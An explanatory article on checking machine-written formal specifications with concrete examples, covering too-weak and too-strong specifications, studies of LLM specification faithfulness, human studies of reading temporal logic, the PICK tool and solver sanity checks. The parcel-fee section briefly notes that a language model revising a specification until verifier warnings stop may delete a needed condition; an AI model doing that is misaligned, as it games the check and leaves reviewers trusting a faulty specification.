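# Checking machine-written specifications with concrete examples and counterexamples

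## Specifications, examples and the two ways a specification can be wrong

A formal specification states which behaviours a system may show and which it may not, in a language with exact rules of meaning. Because the meaning is exact, a computer can check a program against it. Specialists have written specifications for compilers and operating-system kernels, but the work is slow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that experts took several person-weeks to write 164 specifications for short Python exercises. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now draft a specification from an English requirement. The people who know what the requirement meant can seldom read the result, but they can tell whether a concrete case should be possible. Example-based review compares their answers with what the specification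 allows.

A specification for a single function usually has a precondition, which states what must hold of the input, and a postcondition, which states how the output must relate to the input. In one exercise that Yang and colleagues use, the program must sort the list items at positions divisible by three and leave the rest alone. The postcondition has three clauses: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions keep their items, and the items at positions divisible by three never decrease. It doesn't prescribe a sorting method, so any correct program meets it. Other specifications govern access requests (who may open which file) or the order of events (the lift door never opens while the lift is moving).

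### Verification and validation

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, while validating the specification means checking that it matches the intent. The intent is what the people responsible want, whether or not anyone has written it down in full. NASA makes the same distinction for finished products, where verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done". But a specification can be validated before anyone has built anything.

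A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input. It does not use the English requirement, so its proof cannot show that the specification matches that requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes verification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input would have excluded this program, but the specification lacks that clause. The paper also uses 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 pass verification. The makers of the pairs required this, so the number does not show how common such mismatches are, but it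 does show that a verifier offers no protection against them.

More computation does not close the gap between a specification and the intent behind it, because the intent is not a formal object. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another would drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. One can specify either reading exactly and prove a program correct against it. Which reading is right depends on the person who asked, and Lahiri concludes that this person is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

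### Examples and the programs that find them

An example, or scenario, is one concrete case, such as an input with its output, an access request with its answer, or a trace, which is a sequence of system states over time. A specification's satisfying examples are the cases it allows, and its violating examples are the cases it forbids. For the faulty sorting specification, the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output is a satisfying example, and the same input with the output 3, 1, 2 is a violating one.

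A model checker is a program that takes a system description and a property and decides whether every trace of the system satisfies the property. If some trace does not, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. An infinite trace usually appears as a finite start followed by a repeating loop. A counterexample shows that the system violates the property, but not which of the two is wrong.

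A model finder, or solver, doesn't need a system. It searches for a case that meets a set of logical constraints. Given the faulty sorting specification and the added constraint that the output be shorter than the input, it would return something like the empty list above. A person could object to that case without any training in logic.

### Four outcomes of a judgment

When a reviewer judges an example, there are two verdicts on it, the reviewer's and the specification's. They can combine in four ways.

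| | Reviewer wants the case allowed | Reviewer wants the case forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification allows it** | Agreement | Error: too weak |
| **Specification forbids it** | Error: too strong | Agreement |

To restate this with sets, let S be the cases the specification allows and I the cases the intent allows. The specification is too weak if some case is in S but not in I, too strong if some case is in I but not in S, and correct only if S = I. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define the errors this way, and call a specification "sound" when S lies within I and "complete" when I lies within S. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round, so a reader has to check which sense each paper uses.

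One task that Dai and colleagues discuss illustrates both errors. A function must return the last position at which a list goes down, or −1 if it never does. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the answer is 1, counting positions from 0. One model repeatedly wrote a specification that allows every right answer but also allows −1 for any list. This is too weak, because a program that misses the drop from 6 to 0 and returns −1 would pass. A different formula is too strong, because it requires a position where the list goes down and so forbids −1 even for lists that only rise. In 30 attempts the model produced the weak version eight times and a correct one five times, so a majority vote among its answers would have picked the weak version.

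One specification can contain both errors. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) includes a machine-written specification for a Java function that swaps upper and lower case and returns every other character unchanged. The verifier accepted the specification even though it allows a lowercase letter to become any capital, so "a" may become "Q". Its precondition also excludes inputs such as "+" and "~", which the function handles correctly.

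The table implies that a reviewer can discover that a specification is too weak only from examples that satisfy it, and that it is too strong only from examples that violate it. A review that shows only one kind of example therefore cannot detect one of the two errors. Without any review, a specification that is too strong may still be noticed, because correct programs fail verification and somebody investigates. One that is too weak lets faulty programs pass, so there is no failure to investigate.

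### A worked example: parental leave

The following rule comes, slightly changed, from the manual for a product of Amazon's cloud business, AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*: full-time employees with at least 12 months of tenure are eligible for parental leave. A machine turns it into

(full-time and tenure ≥ 12) implies eligible.

An "implies" statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. This one therefore forbids refusing leave to a qualified employee but doesn't limit who else may get it. The company meant "if and only if", so that qualified employees are eligible and nobody else is. Part of the problem is that the English sentence fits both readings.

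Three facts matter. Tenure needs only two values, 11 and 12 months, which fall on either side of the threshold. The other two facts also need only two values each, so there are eight cases.

| Case | Full-time | Tenure (months) | Eligible | Written rule | Intended rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 12 | yes | allows | allows | agreement |
| 2 | yes | 12 | no | forbids | forbids | agreement |
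| 3 | yes | 11 | yes | allows | forbids | too weak |
| 4 | yes | 11 | no | allows | allows | agreement |
| 5 | no | 12 | yes | allows | forbids | too weak |
| 6 | no | 12 | no | allows | allows | agreement |
| 7 | no | 11 | yes | allows | forbids | too weak |
| 8 | no | 11 | no | allows | allows | agreement |

The written rule forbids only case 2, while the intended rule also forbids cases 3, 5 and 7. A reviewer who saw none of those last three cases would have no reason to object. Someone asked to illustrate the rule would probably pick case 1, and perhaps case 2 as its opposite, and both look right. Showing the reviewer everything the written rule forbids would not reveal the error either, because that is only case 2. A program that grants leave to every employee satisfies the written rule, so a verifier would prove it correct.

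A rule can be too strong and too weak at once. If the machine had written "if and only if" but put the threshold at more than 12 months, the rule would wrongly forbid case 1 and wrongly allow case 2. It would handle the other six cases correctly.

Models have mistakenly written "implies" instead of "if and only if" in specifications. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, re-examined a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and no element to occur twice, and expert reviewers had labelled it strong. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the result should contain both 4 and 5, but the specification also allows 4 alone, 5 alone, or an empty result. Lahiri found the fault by automatically altering the expected outputs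 and checking whether the specification still accepted them. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" fixed it.

### How often models write unfaithful specifications

The most direct measurement comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026). In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, they gave three models a requirement in English and a program, and asked for a specification for checking the program against the requirement. The models were not told whether the program was correct. The researchers call this setting "bimodal" because it has two sources of information. They used 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 C programs by human contestants, 500 of them correct and 903 incorrect. The models wrote the specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C, and a verifier called Frama-C checked the programs against them.

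When a program is incorrect, a faithful specification must make verification fail, because the program does not meet the requirement. But verification also fails with a nonsensical specification, so failure alone proves little. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each specification on up to 40 test cases, counted how often it accepted the program's wrong answers and rejected its right ones, and combined these counts with the verifier's result. The table gives their categories and the numbers for the 903 incorrect programs.

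| Category | Meaning | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | matches the requirement; verification fails, as it should | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong | verification fails, but the specification does not match the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | verification passes because the specification follows the faulty program | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak | verification passes because the specification is too weak to expose the fault | 35 | 6 | 33 |
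| Other | no reliable classification | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid | fails the syntax check | 413 | 176 | 390 |

For each model, only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that was both well formed and faithful. Among well-formed specifications, 45% were faithful for GPT-5.4-mini, 32% for GPT-5.5 and 43% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. Misled and weak specifications do the most harm because the verifier then certifies a faulty program. Together they made up 17%, 5% and 13% of the well-formed specifications, respectively. A weak specification is too weak in the sense defined above. A misled one will often err in both directions, allowing the program's wrong answer and forbidding the right one.

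Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for every model, which may be because a specification that mirrors the code is easier to prove. In the same study, specifications for the 500 correct programs passed verification more often when the models were given only the code (22.7%) than when they were also given the requirement (18.5%). Selecting specifications by whether they verify therefore favours copies of the program, which pass even when the program is wrong.

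These rates are rough. GPT-5.5 tended to write specifications too elaborate for the automatic method to classify, and when people read 50 of them, they judged 15 correct, while the automatic method had found 7. The automatic method can also label a specification correct when it is too strong, because it ignores right answers that the specification rejects. The researchers also switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and used contest problems, which are clearer than most industrial requirements.

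Other studies address some of these doubts. Dai and colleagues gave the models no program to copy and counted only specifications that a solver could parse. On short Python tasks, between 18% and 42% of directly generated specifications allowed all the reference answers and caught every faulty program in the test. On harder contest problems, the range was 9% to 28%. The highest figures came from a model with thinking mode on. The same model reached 35% and 20% without it, so reasoning helped, but most specifications were still wrong or unconfirmed. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 Java specifications that had already passed verification, most of them written by language models, some of which are now old. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In their tests, only 35.6% of the verified specifications held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

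Yang and colleagues are more optimistic. Only 28% of the 164 specifications written by the best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed every check, but they attribute much of the loss to invalid syntax and to proofs that were too hard. The same model completed the proofs for just 30% of the specifications that experts had written, which supports their point about hard proofs. They also found that the model-written specifications that compiled were often precise. However, their prompts included a correct program for each task. Wang and colleagues' study is closer to the situation of a reviewer whose program may be faulty.

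### The order of a review

1. Decide what the reviewers will see: the formula, a version of it in English, concrete examples, or some combination.
2. Run automatic sanity checks on the specification, and remove contradictions and trivial conditions before taking up anyone's time.
3. If a system already passes the specification, check that it does not pass for an irrelevant reason.
4. Generate satisfying, violating and boundary examples.
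5. Show the examples to people who know the intent, and record their judgments.
6. Turn the judgments into tests, repair the specification, and repeat the earlier checks after each change.
7. Decide how much confidence the approved examples justify.

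## Choosing what reviewers see: formulas or examples

A reviewer can judge the specification itself, an English version of it, or concrete cases that it allows and forbids. Most of the relevant experiments use temporal logics, which are languages for describing behaviour over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of states, with operators for "always", "eventually", "in the next state" and "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities in a similar way and adds time limits, as in "between seconds 0 and 10, the distance to the wall always stays above 2 metres".

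### How well people judge a formula by reading it

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to validate STL specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. A blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red opponents. Each participant saw 30 game boards, each with a specification of the plans that blue might follow, and chose one of three answers. The specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game. It was invalid if no plan could satisfy it, or if some plan satisfied it and still lost.

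Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%.

Participants tended to err by approving specifications. Most of their answers were right when the specification was valid, but a large majority were wrong when it was too weak and let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One such plan shows only that blue can win under the specification, and participants were asked whether blue always wins.

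The study used three formats: the raw formula, a version that replaced every symbol with English words on indented lines, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. Participants more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, did score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who counted as familiar were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

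The task was new to everyone and mistakes had few consequences, so the 45% is not an estimate of how professional reviewers would perform. But it casts doubt on the common assumption that people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. Siu and colleagues also searched the literature and found 25 papers that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

### What people misread in temporal logic

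In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the misunderstandings themselves. They used a first round with 90 students to develop the questions, then gave three tasks to 57 students on a university logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students from a later year of the course. The table shows how often each group made mistakes.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
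|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row counts only errors that the researchers could attribute to a particular misconception, so the full rates may be higher. The questions also differed between tasks, and a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Even so, people seem to handle a single trace better than a formula as a whole.

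Participants often misread "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires the green light to come on at some point, but about half of the first student group and nine of the 11 later students thought it allowed the red light to stay on for ever. Many also read a formula without "always" as applying to every state of a trace, when it applies only to the first. Leaving out an "always" was also the most common error in every group when participants wrote formulas themselves. A lift specification with this error would forbid an open door only at the moment the lift is switched on.

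A third error is harder to see. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Several people wrote a formula meaning that the light is on in some state and off in every later state. That formula also allows the light to be on in earlier states.

| Trace of the red light | Intended rule | Formula as written |
|---|---|---|
| off, on, then off for ever | allows | allows |
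| on, off, on, then off for ever | forbids | allows |
| off for ever | forbids | forbids |

Two formal-methods researchers, twelve students in the first group and three in the second made this mistake. Yet anyone who understands the English sentence can see, without knowing LTL, that the second trace breaks the rule because the light comes on twice. But a person or program must first pick out that trace.

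In Greenman and colleagues' trace task, participants still had to read the formula to decide whether the trace satisfied it. Example-based review has a program check this and asks the person only about the intent. This removes the misreadings described above, but perhaps not the tendency to approve. Siu and colleagues re-analysed the data from the trace task and found that participants had more trouble recognising a violation than a match.

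### PICK: choosing between formulas by judging cases

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout), a tool based on this division of labour. Its users never have to read a formula.

1. The user describes the requirement in English.
2. A language model writes several candidate formulas, by default about four.
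3. PICK removes duplicates by checking which candidates mean the same thing, even if they look different.
4. It computes two concrete scenarios on which the remaining candidates disagree and shows them side by side.
5. The user accepts or rejects each scenario, or answers "unsure".
6. PICK scores every candidate against the answers and repeats from step 4 until one candidate, or none, remains.

The scoring is deliberately asymmetric so that a candidate cannot win merely because the user disliked all the others. When the user accepts a scenario, each candidate that allows it gets an upvote and each candidate that forbids it gets a downvote. When the user rejects a scenario, each candidate that allows it gets a downvote, but those that forbid it get nothing. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and a winner needs at least one upvote.

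Prasad and colleagues give an example with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The user wants a pattern for Unix file paths, and the model offers four candidates. The table shows each candidate's upvotes and downvotes after each answer.

| String shown | User's answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
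| ../a/ | accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down: out | 2 up, 0 down |
| /a | accept | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down: out | out | 3 up, 0 down |
| // | reject | 2 up, 2 down: out | out | out | 3 up, 0 down |

The user can choose between the four patterns by making four easy judgments instead of comparing the patterns directly, which few users would want to do. The user can also change an earlier answer, which may restore an eliminated candidate.

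Sometimes the user's answers rule out every candidate. The user may have made a mistake or have inconsistent ideas about what they want, or the model may have failed to produce a correct formula. It is useful to discover any of these problems before anyone relies on a formula. The user can then reword the request, and PICK automatically applies all the earlier answers to the new candidates.

#### Where the scenarios come from

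For any two candidates, PICK must be able to compute the set of cases that each allows but the other forbids, and produce a member of either set. This restricts it to formal languages in which a program can negate formulas, combine them and decide whether two are equivalent. These include regular expressions, LTL and many access-control policies with a limited number of people and files.

The parental-leave rule from the previous section shows why it is useful to search for cases on which candidate specifications disagree. If one candidate uses "implies" and another uses "if and only if", they differ only on the three cases in which an unqualified employee receives leave. The search can return only those cases, and two rejections would eliminate the "implies" version.

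This works only if the right version, or at least a different one, is among the candidates. If the model wrote "implies" every time, there would be only one distinct candidate, and PICK would show one case that this rule allows and one that it forbids. Only three of the seven cases it allows are wrong, so choosing uniformly at random among them would miss the error more often than not. While several candidates remain, PICK does not look for cases on which they all agree, so it can miss an error that they share.

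Variety among the candidates therefore matters. To produce it, Prasad and colleagues suggest using several models, asking one model repeatedly, or making small changes to a formula, some of which reproduce known human mistakes such as a missing "always". PICK also accepts scenarios that the model proposes or the user types in, even if the candidates agree on them.

#### Design choices

The limit of two downvotes came from pilot studies. With a limit of one, many participants eliminated every candidate, because a single mistake was enough to remove the right one. A higher limit tolerates mistakes but requires more answers, and sometimes too few strings distinguish the candidates. For example, a pattern that matches any number of a's and one that matches any number except zero differ only on the empty string. PICK lowers the limit when this happens.

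It also stops searching for better scenarios after about a second so that reviewers don't lose patience. It shows scenarios in pairs because research on learning suggests that people notice differences more easily when they see two cases together.

### What the PICK experiments found

Prasad and colleagues recruited crowd workers with programming experience and tested regular expressions and access-control policies, with 50 people in each of three groups. The first group chose from the list of candidates, or answered that none was right, without seeing any scenarios. The other two groups judged scenarios, but only the second could see the list. The table shows how many in each group reached the right result, and a dagger marks a significant difference from the first group.

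| Problem | List only | Scenarios and list | Scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regular expressions* | | | |
| Words with b in every even position | 22% | 60% † | 72% † |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% † |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% † | 66% † |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| *Access-control policies* | | | |
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% † | 70% † |
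| Student grades | 46% | 68% † | 66% |
| Firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Scenarios helped most on the first problem. Words had to consist of the letters a and b, contain at least two letters, and have a b in every even position. Of the 50 people who saw only the list, 19 chose a pattern that looks right but matches only words of even length, so it wrongly rejects "aba". Experience with regular expressions didn't help much. Thirteen people in this group said they used them regularly, and none of them solved both this problem and the one about dates.

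The result for dates needs more caution. None of the four candidates was correct, so the right outcome was to eliminate them all. A participant who judged the dates carefully would do that, but a careless participant with contradictory answers might do it too and would count as correct. In the access-control study, people who judged scenarios were two to four times as likely as the list-only group to end with no policy, although every problem there had a correct one. (The researchers had not planned this comparison and offer it only as an observation.)

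The gains on times and grades are also less certain than the daggers suggest. Both only just passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which the study did not tighten to account for the number of comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the word pattern and the accounting policy. Still, neither scenario group did worse than the list-only group on any problem.

With scenarios, average accuracy across the problems rose from about 40% to between 64% and 70% for regular expressions, and from 44% to about 66% for policies, so about a third of the results were still wrong. Someone who picks the wrong policy from a list usually ends up with one that closely resembles the right one, and the error may go unnoticed for a long time. Eliminating every candidate is less harmful because the reviewer at least knows that the work isn't finished.

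Showing the list next to the scenarios made no significant difference. Most participants in both scenario groups said that seeing the list was, or would be, useful, so the released version lets users choose whether to see it.

#### Temporal logic

For LTL, Prasad and colleagues took three problems from earlier studies, including the question about a red light that is on in exactly one state. The candidates were the correct and incorrect formulas that participants in those studies had written. Fifty crowd workers judged pictures of traces and never saw the formulas. They reached the correct formula in 56.0% of attempts. The trained participants in the two earlier studies had written a correct formula in 43.3% and 44.0% of attempts.

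Most of this lead came from the red-light problem, the only one of the three with a significant difference. The crowd workers also had an advantage, because choosing among candidates that include the right formula is generally easier than writing one from scratch, as the trained participants had to do. The study therefore shows that people with no training in LTL can select the right formula about as often as trained people can write it, but not that untrained people with examples understand LTL better. The crowd workers' position is close to that of a reviewer who receives several drafts from a language model.

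Participants who reached the right answer did so with moderate effort, making a median of 8 judgments when there were 3 candidates, 16 when there were 7, and 14 when there were 9.

#### How far the results carry over

Prasad and colleagues kept all the problems small to give the list-only group a fair chance, but real access-control policies can run to hundreds of lines. Nobody has measured how policy length affects the gap, but longer policies would probably widen it, since they are harder to compare by eye while each scenario stays the same size.

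The participants were also judging someone else's intent. They read a description and were marked correct if they reached the formula the researchers had in mind. A person who needs the rule may care more and notice more, but may also discover that the description was wrong, which the study could not record. Although the crowd workers were new to LTL, they had programmed before and knew some Boolean logic, so the experiments did not include people like staff who know a company's leave policy but have never written code.

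The study has two other gaps that matter for planning a review. It does not report how long participants took, because crowd workers may do other things while working on the task. It also compared PICK with unaided choice from a list, not with other methods that use examples, such as asking people to write their own tests.

### Why practice in reading formulas has helped less

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) followed up the capture-the-flag result by testing whether active learning improves how people validate STL specifications. Active learning here is a teaching method in which learners work through material themselves instead of only reading it. One group had no active learning, another had it, and a third had it with feedback. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses the term in a different, technical sense,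 for a program that learns a formula by asking a person to label traces and answer questions in plain language.

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. This is well above the 45% in the earlier study, but active learning cannot explain the increase if the group without it did about as well. Hurley and colleagues conclude that the claimed value of formal specifications for human readers still lacks support.

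This is compatible with the PICK results because the tasks differ. In Siu and colleagues' task, a specification is valid only if it allows at least one plan and every plan it allows wins the game. A participant has to consider all the allowed plans, of which there may be an enormous number, and overlooking one can make the answer wrong. A PICK user looks at one case at a time and says whether it should be possible. The program compares the whole sets to find cases on which candidates differ, and applies each answer to every candidate. Better teaching may have helped so little in Siu and colleagues' task because it does not change the number of plans a participant has to consider.

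Siu and colleagues considered a task with single traces but preferred their own. They argued that, in practice, an operator is more likely to check a set of rules than to work through a large number of traces. This objection is fair if someone has to choose the traces by hand or judge randomly chosen ones, but it is much weaker when a solver selects them, because 8 to 16 judgments were enough in the LTL study. Siu and colleagues also suggest two improvements that would bring their task closer to this approach: letting people choose between several specifications instead of approving one, and showing example behaviour next to the specification.

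The drawback of judging cases is that approving a dozen plans cannot establish that every allowed plan wins, which was the original question. A model checker can establish this if someone has formally defined winning, but reviewers then need to check that definition with examples.

### Prose as a third option

A program can also turn a formula back into English and ask the reviewer to approve the sentence. Reading a sentence is quick, but English can hide the fault the reviewer is looking for. A faithful paraphrase of the "implies" version of the parental-leave rule could be the company's original sentence, which a reviewer would approve. In the capture-the-flag study, participants did no better with the English format than with the raw formula.

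*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful version, though for programs rather than specifications. Its system translates a Python program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules that preserve conditions, loops and the order of steps. A language model writes short phrases only for the parts that the rules cannot make readable, such as calls to software libraries. The system then compares the English with the user's request, highlights lines that may not match, and shows the user a specific question about each one. For example, if the program drops incomplete records and the request doesn't say what to do with them, the question could be whether the user intended that.

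The approach has a sound basis. Yuan and colleagues examined about 400 bugs in programs written by two language models and found that people could recognise 82–83% of them from the English description alone. Nearly half of the recognisable bugs arose because the request left something unspecified.

There is little evidence from users. Eight people, half of them professional programmers, each did eight tasks, two with each of four methods. One of the other methods, TiCoder, asks users to approve or reject test cases, so comparing it with the prose method is the closest we have here to comparing prose with examples. Participants rated the prose method higher for finding faults and understanding the code, and found it less work than the tests. But each method had only 16 attempts, and the prose method slowed people down on short tasks.

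In the main results, the share of correct programs rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, but the user was played by a language model that could consult a correct program. The method also combines prose with highlighting, questions and automatic repair, so its success cannot be credited to prose alone. Like PICK, it asks people small, specific questions rather than to approve a whole document, and that may matter more than whether the questions contain sentences or cases.

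### When each view suits

Examples should be the default when a single case is small and self-contained. An access request names a person, an action and a file, however long the policy is. A date is a short string, and two or three states are often enough to distinguish two LTL formulas. To judge cases like these, the reviewer only needs to know what was intended.

Examples work less well when a person cannot judge a case at a glance. Prasad and colleagues left out SQL, the standard language for database queries, partly for this reason. A reviewer has to work through the underlying data to decide whether a query has returned the right table, and looking at a total over thousands of rows reveals almost nothing about whether it is correct. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about programs for data analysis and finance. For these programs, a line of prose such as "leave out days without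 trades" is easier to judge than a result with six decimal places. Where possible, fixed rules should generate the prose from the formula or program, and it is better to ask reviewers about a particular line than to ask them to approve the whole text.

The formula is worth showing to reviewers who can read it, as a supplement to the examples. They may notice that it refers to the wrong field or omits a clause from the requirement. No example would reveal the omission if every candidate formula lacked the same clause. Still, these reviewers' approval should not replace the examples, because the trained readers in the STL study were confident even when they were wrong.

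Examples also help the people who write formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that draws a signal that satisfies a given STL formula. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations, and report that it helped them find gaps between their formulas and what they meant, even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is their impression, not an experimental result, but it fits the other findings, and drawing a few signals before sharing a formula takes little effort.

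Whichever view a team chooses, the wording of the question affects the result. Asking "Is this specification correct?" encourages reviewers to approve it and requires them to imagine every case. Reviewers already know the answer to a specific question such as "Should an employee with 11 months of tenure get leave?"

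## Checking the specification on its own for contradictions and trivial conditions

A program can find some faults in a specification without comparing it to a system or knowing what anyone wanted. For example, a rule that applies only to parcels weighing both less than 2 kg and more than 20 kg can never apply, so it is wrong whatever the intent was. These checks can therefore run before reviewers see any examples.

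### Five questions for a solver

Let P be the precondition on an input x, and Q the postcondition, which relates x to an output y. Q usually has several clauses, and a clause may have the form "if C, then D". In the table, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies".

| Check | Question | In logic | The solver searches for | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
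| Satisfiability | Can P be true at all? | ∃x P(x) | an x that meets P | no such case |
| Feasibility | Does every x that meets P have some y that meets Q? | ∀x (P(x) → ∃y Q(x, y)) | an x that meets P but has no such y | a case |
| Triviality | Is Q true of every output? | ∀x ∀y (P(x) → Q(x, y)) | an x that meets P with a y that violates Q | no such case |
| Redundancy | Do the other clauses imply this one? | ∀x ∀y (P ∧ other clauses → this clause) | a case that meets P and the other clauses but violates this one | no such case |
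| Dead rule | Can "if C, then D" ever apply? | ∃x (P(x) ∧ C(x)) | an x that meets P and C | no such case |

If the precondition is unsatisfiable or the postcondition is trivial, every program meets the specification. If the specification is infeasible, no program that always finishes can meet it. Redundant clauses and dead rules do not change what the specification allows, but they are often a sign of a nearby mistake, because people seldom mean to write a clause that has no effect.

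### A worked case: parcel fees

Suppose a shop wants a function that sets the delivery fee for small parcels (under 2 kg) and large parcels (over 20 kg). A model writes the following specification, where w is the parcel's weight in whole kilograms and is at least 1.

- Precondition: w < 2 and w > 20.
- Clause A: the fee is at least 0.
- Clause B: the fee is between 5 and 12.
- Clause C: if w > 20, the fee is at least 15.
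- Clause D: if w is between 2 and 20, the fee is 8.

In the English request, "and" joins two groups of parcels. The formula needs "or", because no parcel belongs to both groups.

No weight meets this specification's precondition, so any program passes verification, even one that returns a fee of −100 for every parcel. The verifier could reject that program only if some weight met the precondition and led to a wrong fee. The next table shows what a solver returns for each check, first for the specification as written and then with "or" in the precondition.

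| Check | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | no weight meets P: **fault** | w = 1 meets P |
| Feasibility | no weight lacks a valid fee | w = 21 has no valid fee: **fault** |
| Triviality | no fee violates Q: **fault** | w = 1 with a fee of 0 violates Q |
| Redundancy | all four clauses are redundant | A and D are redundant |
| Dead rule | C and D never apply | D never applies |

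With "and", the specification appears feasible because no weight is permitted, so none can lack a fee. Three other checks raise alarms, all with the same cause. It therefore makes sense to check satisfiability first and ignore the other results until that check passes.

Repairing the precondition exposes a second fault. The fee for a 21 kg parcel must be at most 12 and at least 15, which is impossible. Clause B was presumably meant for small parcels only. Clause A is harmless. Clause D could be left over from an older price list, or the shop may have wanted the function to cover medium parcels too, and only the shop can say which.

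A solver can show that the precondition is contradictory but not how to correct it. Deleting "w < 2" would also remove the contradiction, but the specification would then no longer cover small parcels. A language model that revises a specification until the warnings stop may well make this kind of repair, so reviewers should still examine examples from the revised version.

### Why feasibility is harder to check

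For the other four checks, the solver looks for one combination of values that meets some constraints, which is what solvers do best, provided the clauses themselves don't contain "for every" or "there is". A feasibility fault is an input for which every output fails, so the solver has to find the input and then rule out all its outputs, and there may be infinitely many. In logical terms, this alternates between "there is" and "for every". The solver can handle this for parcel fees, which need only simple arithmetic, but with lists, strings or recursive functions it often stops without an answer or runs out of time.

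No separate check is needed if a verifier has already proved that some program meets the specification and always finishes, because that program produces a valid output for every permitted input. The proof that it finishes is essential. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) shows a C function that loops forever on positive inputs and whose last line returns 42. With termination checks switched off, the Frama-C verifier accepts the claim that the function returns 0.

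Often nobody has written the program yet, but a verifier can still check other code that calls the missing function by assuming that the function meets its specification. In an example from the documentation of Dafny (2023), a function Find must return a position strictly between a start and an end position. Its precondition is satisfiable, but the caller passes 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. The verifier then assumes that Find returns such a number and accepts a false claim about the result.

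Dafny and Frama-C can detect this by checking whether the promised result is contradictory at that call. This is much easier because it covers only the inputs possible there, but it misses the fault if no existing caller passes adjacent positions. If there are no callers, a team can choose some inputs, especially extreme ones, and ask a solver for one valid output for each. If the solver proves that any of these inputs has no valid output, the specification is infeasible, but finding outputs for all of them doesn't rule out a contradiction on other inputs.

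### Trying to prove something false

Verifiers can use their ordinary proof methods to look for contradictions. Frama-C inserts the claim "false" at selected points in a program and tries to prove it. "False" cannot follow from consistent assumptions, so if the proof succeeds, either the assumptions contradict each other or no permitted run of the program reaches that point. Blanchard and colleagues call these claims smoke tests.

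The simplest example is a function that returns its input unchanged. The precondition requires the input to be both below 0 and above 0, and the postcondition is that the result equals 42. Frama-C proves everything it has to. With smoke tests switched on, it also proves "false" at the start of the function and reports the problem. A contradiction may also involve other parts of the file. In another example, the precondition requires a constant to be negative, while an axiom (a statement the verifier accepts without proof) makes it at least 0.

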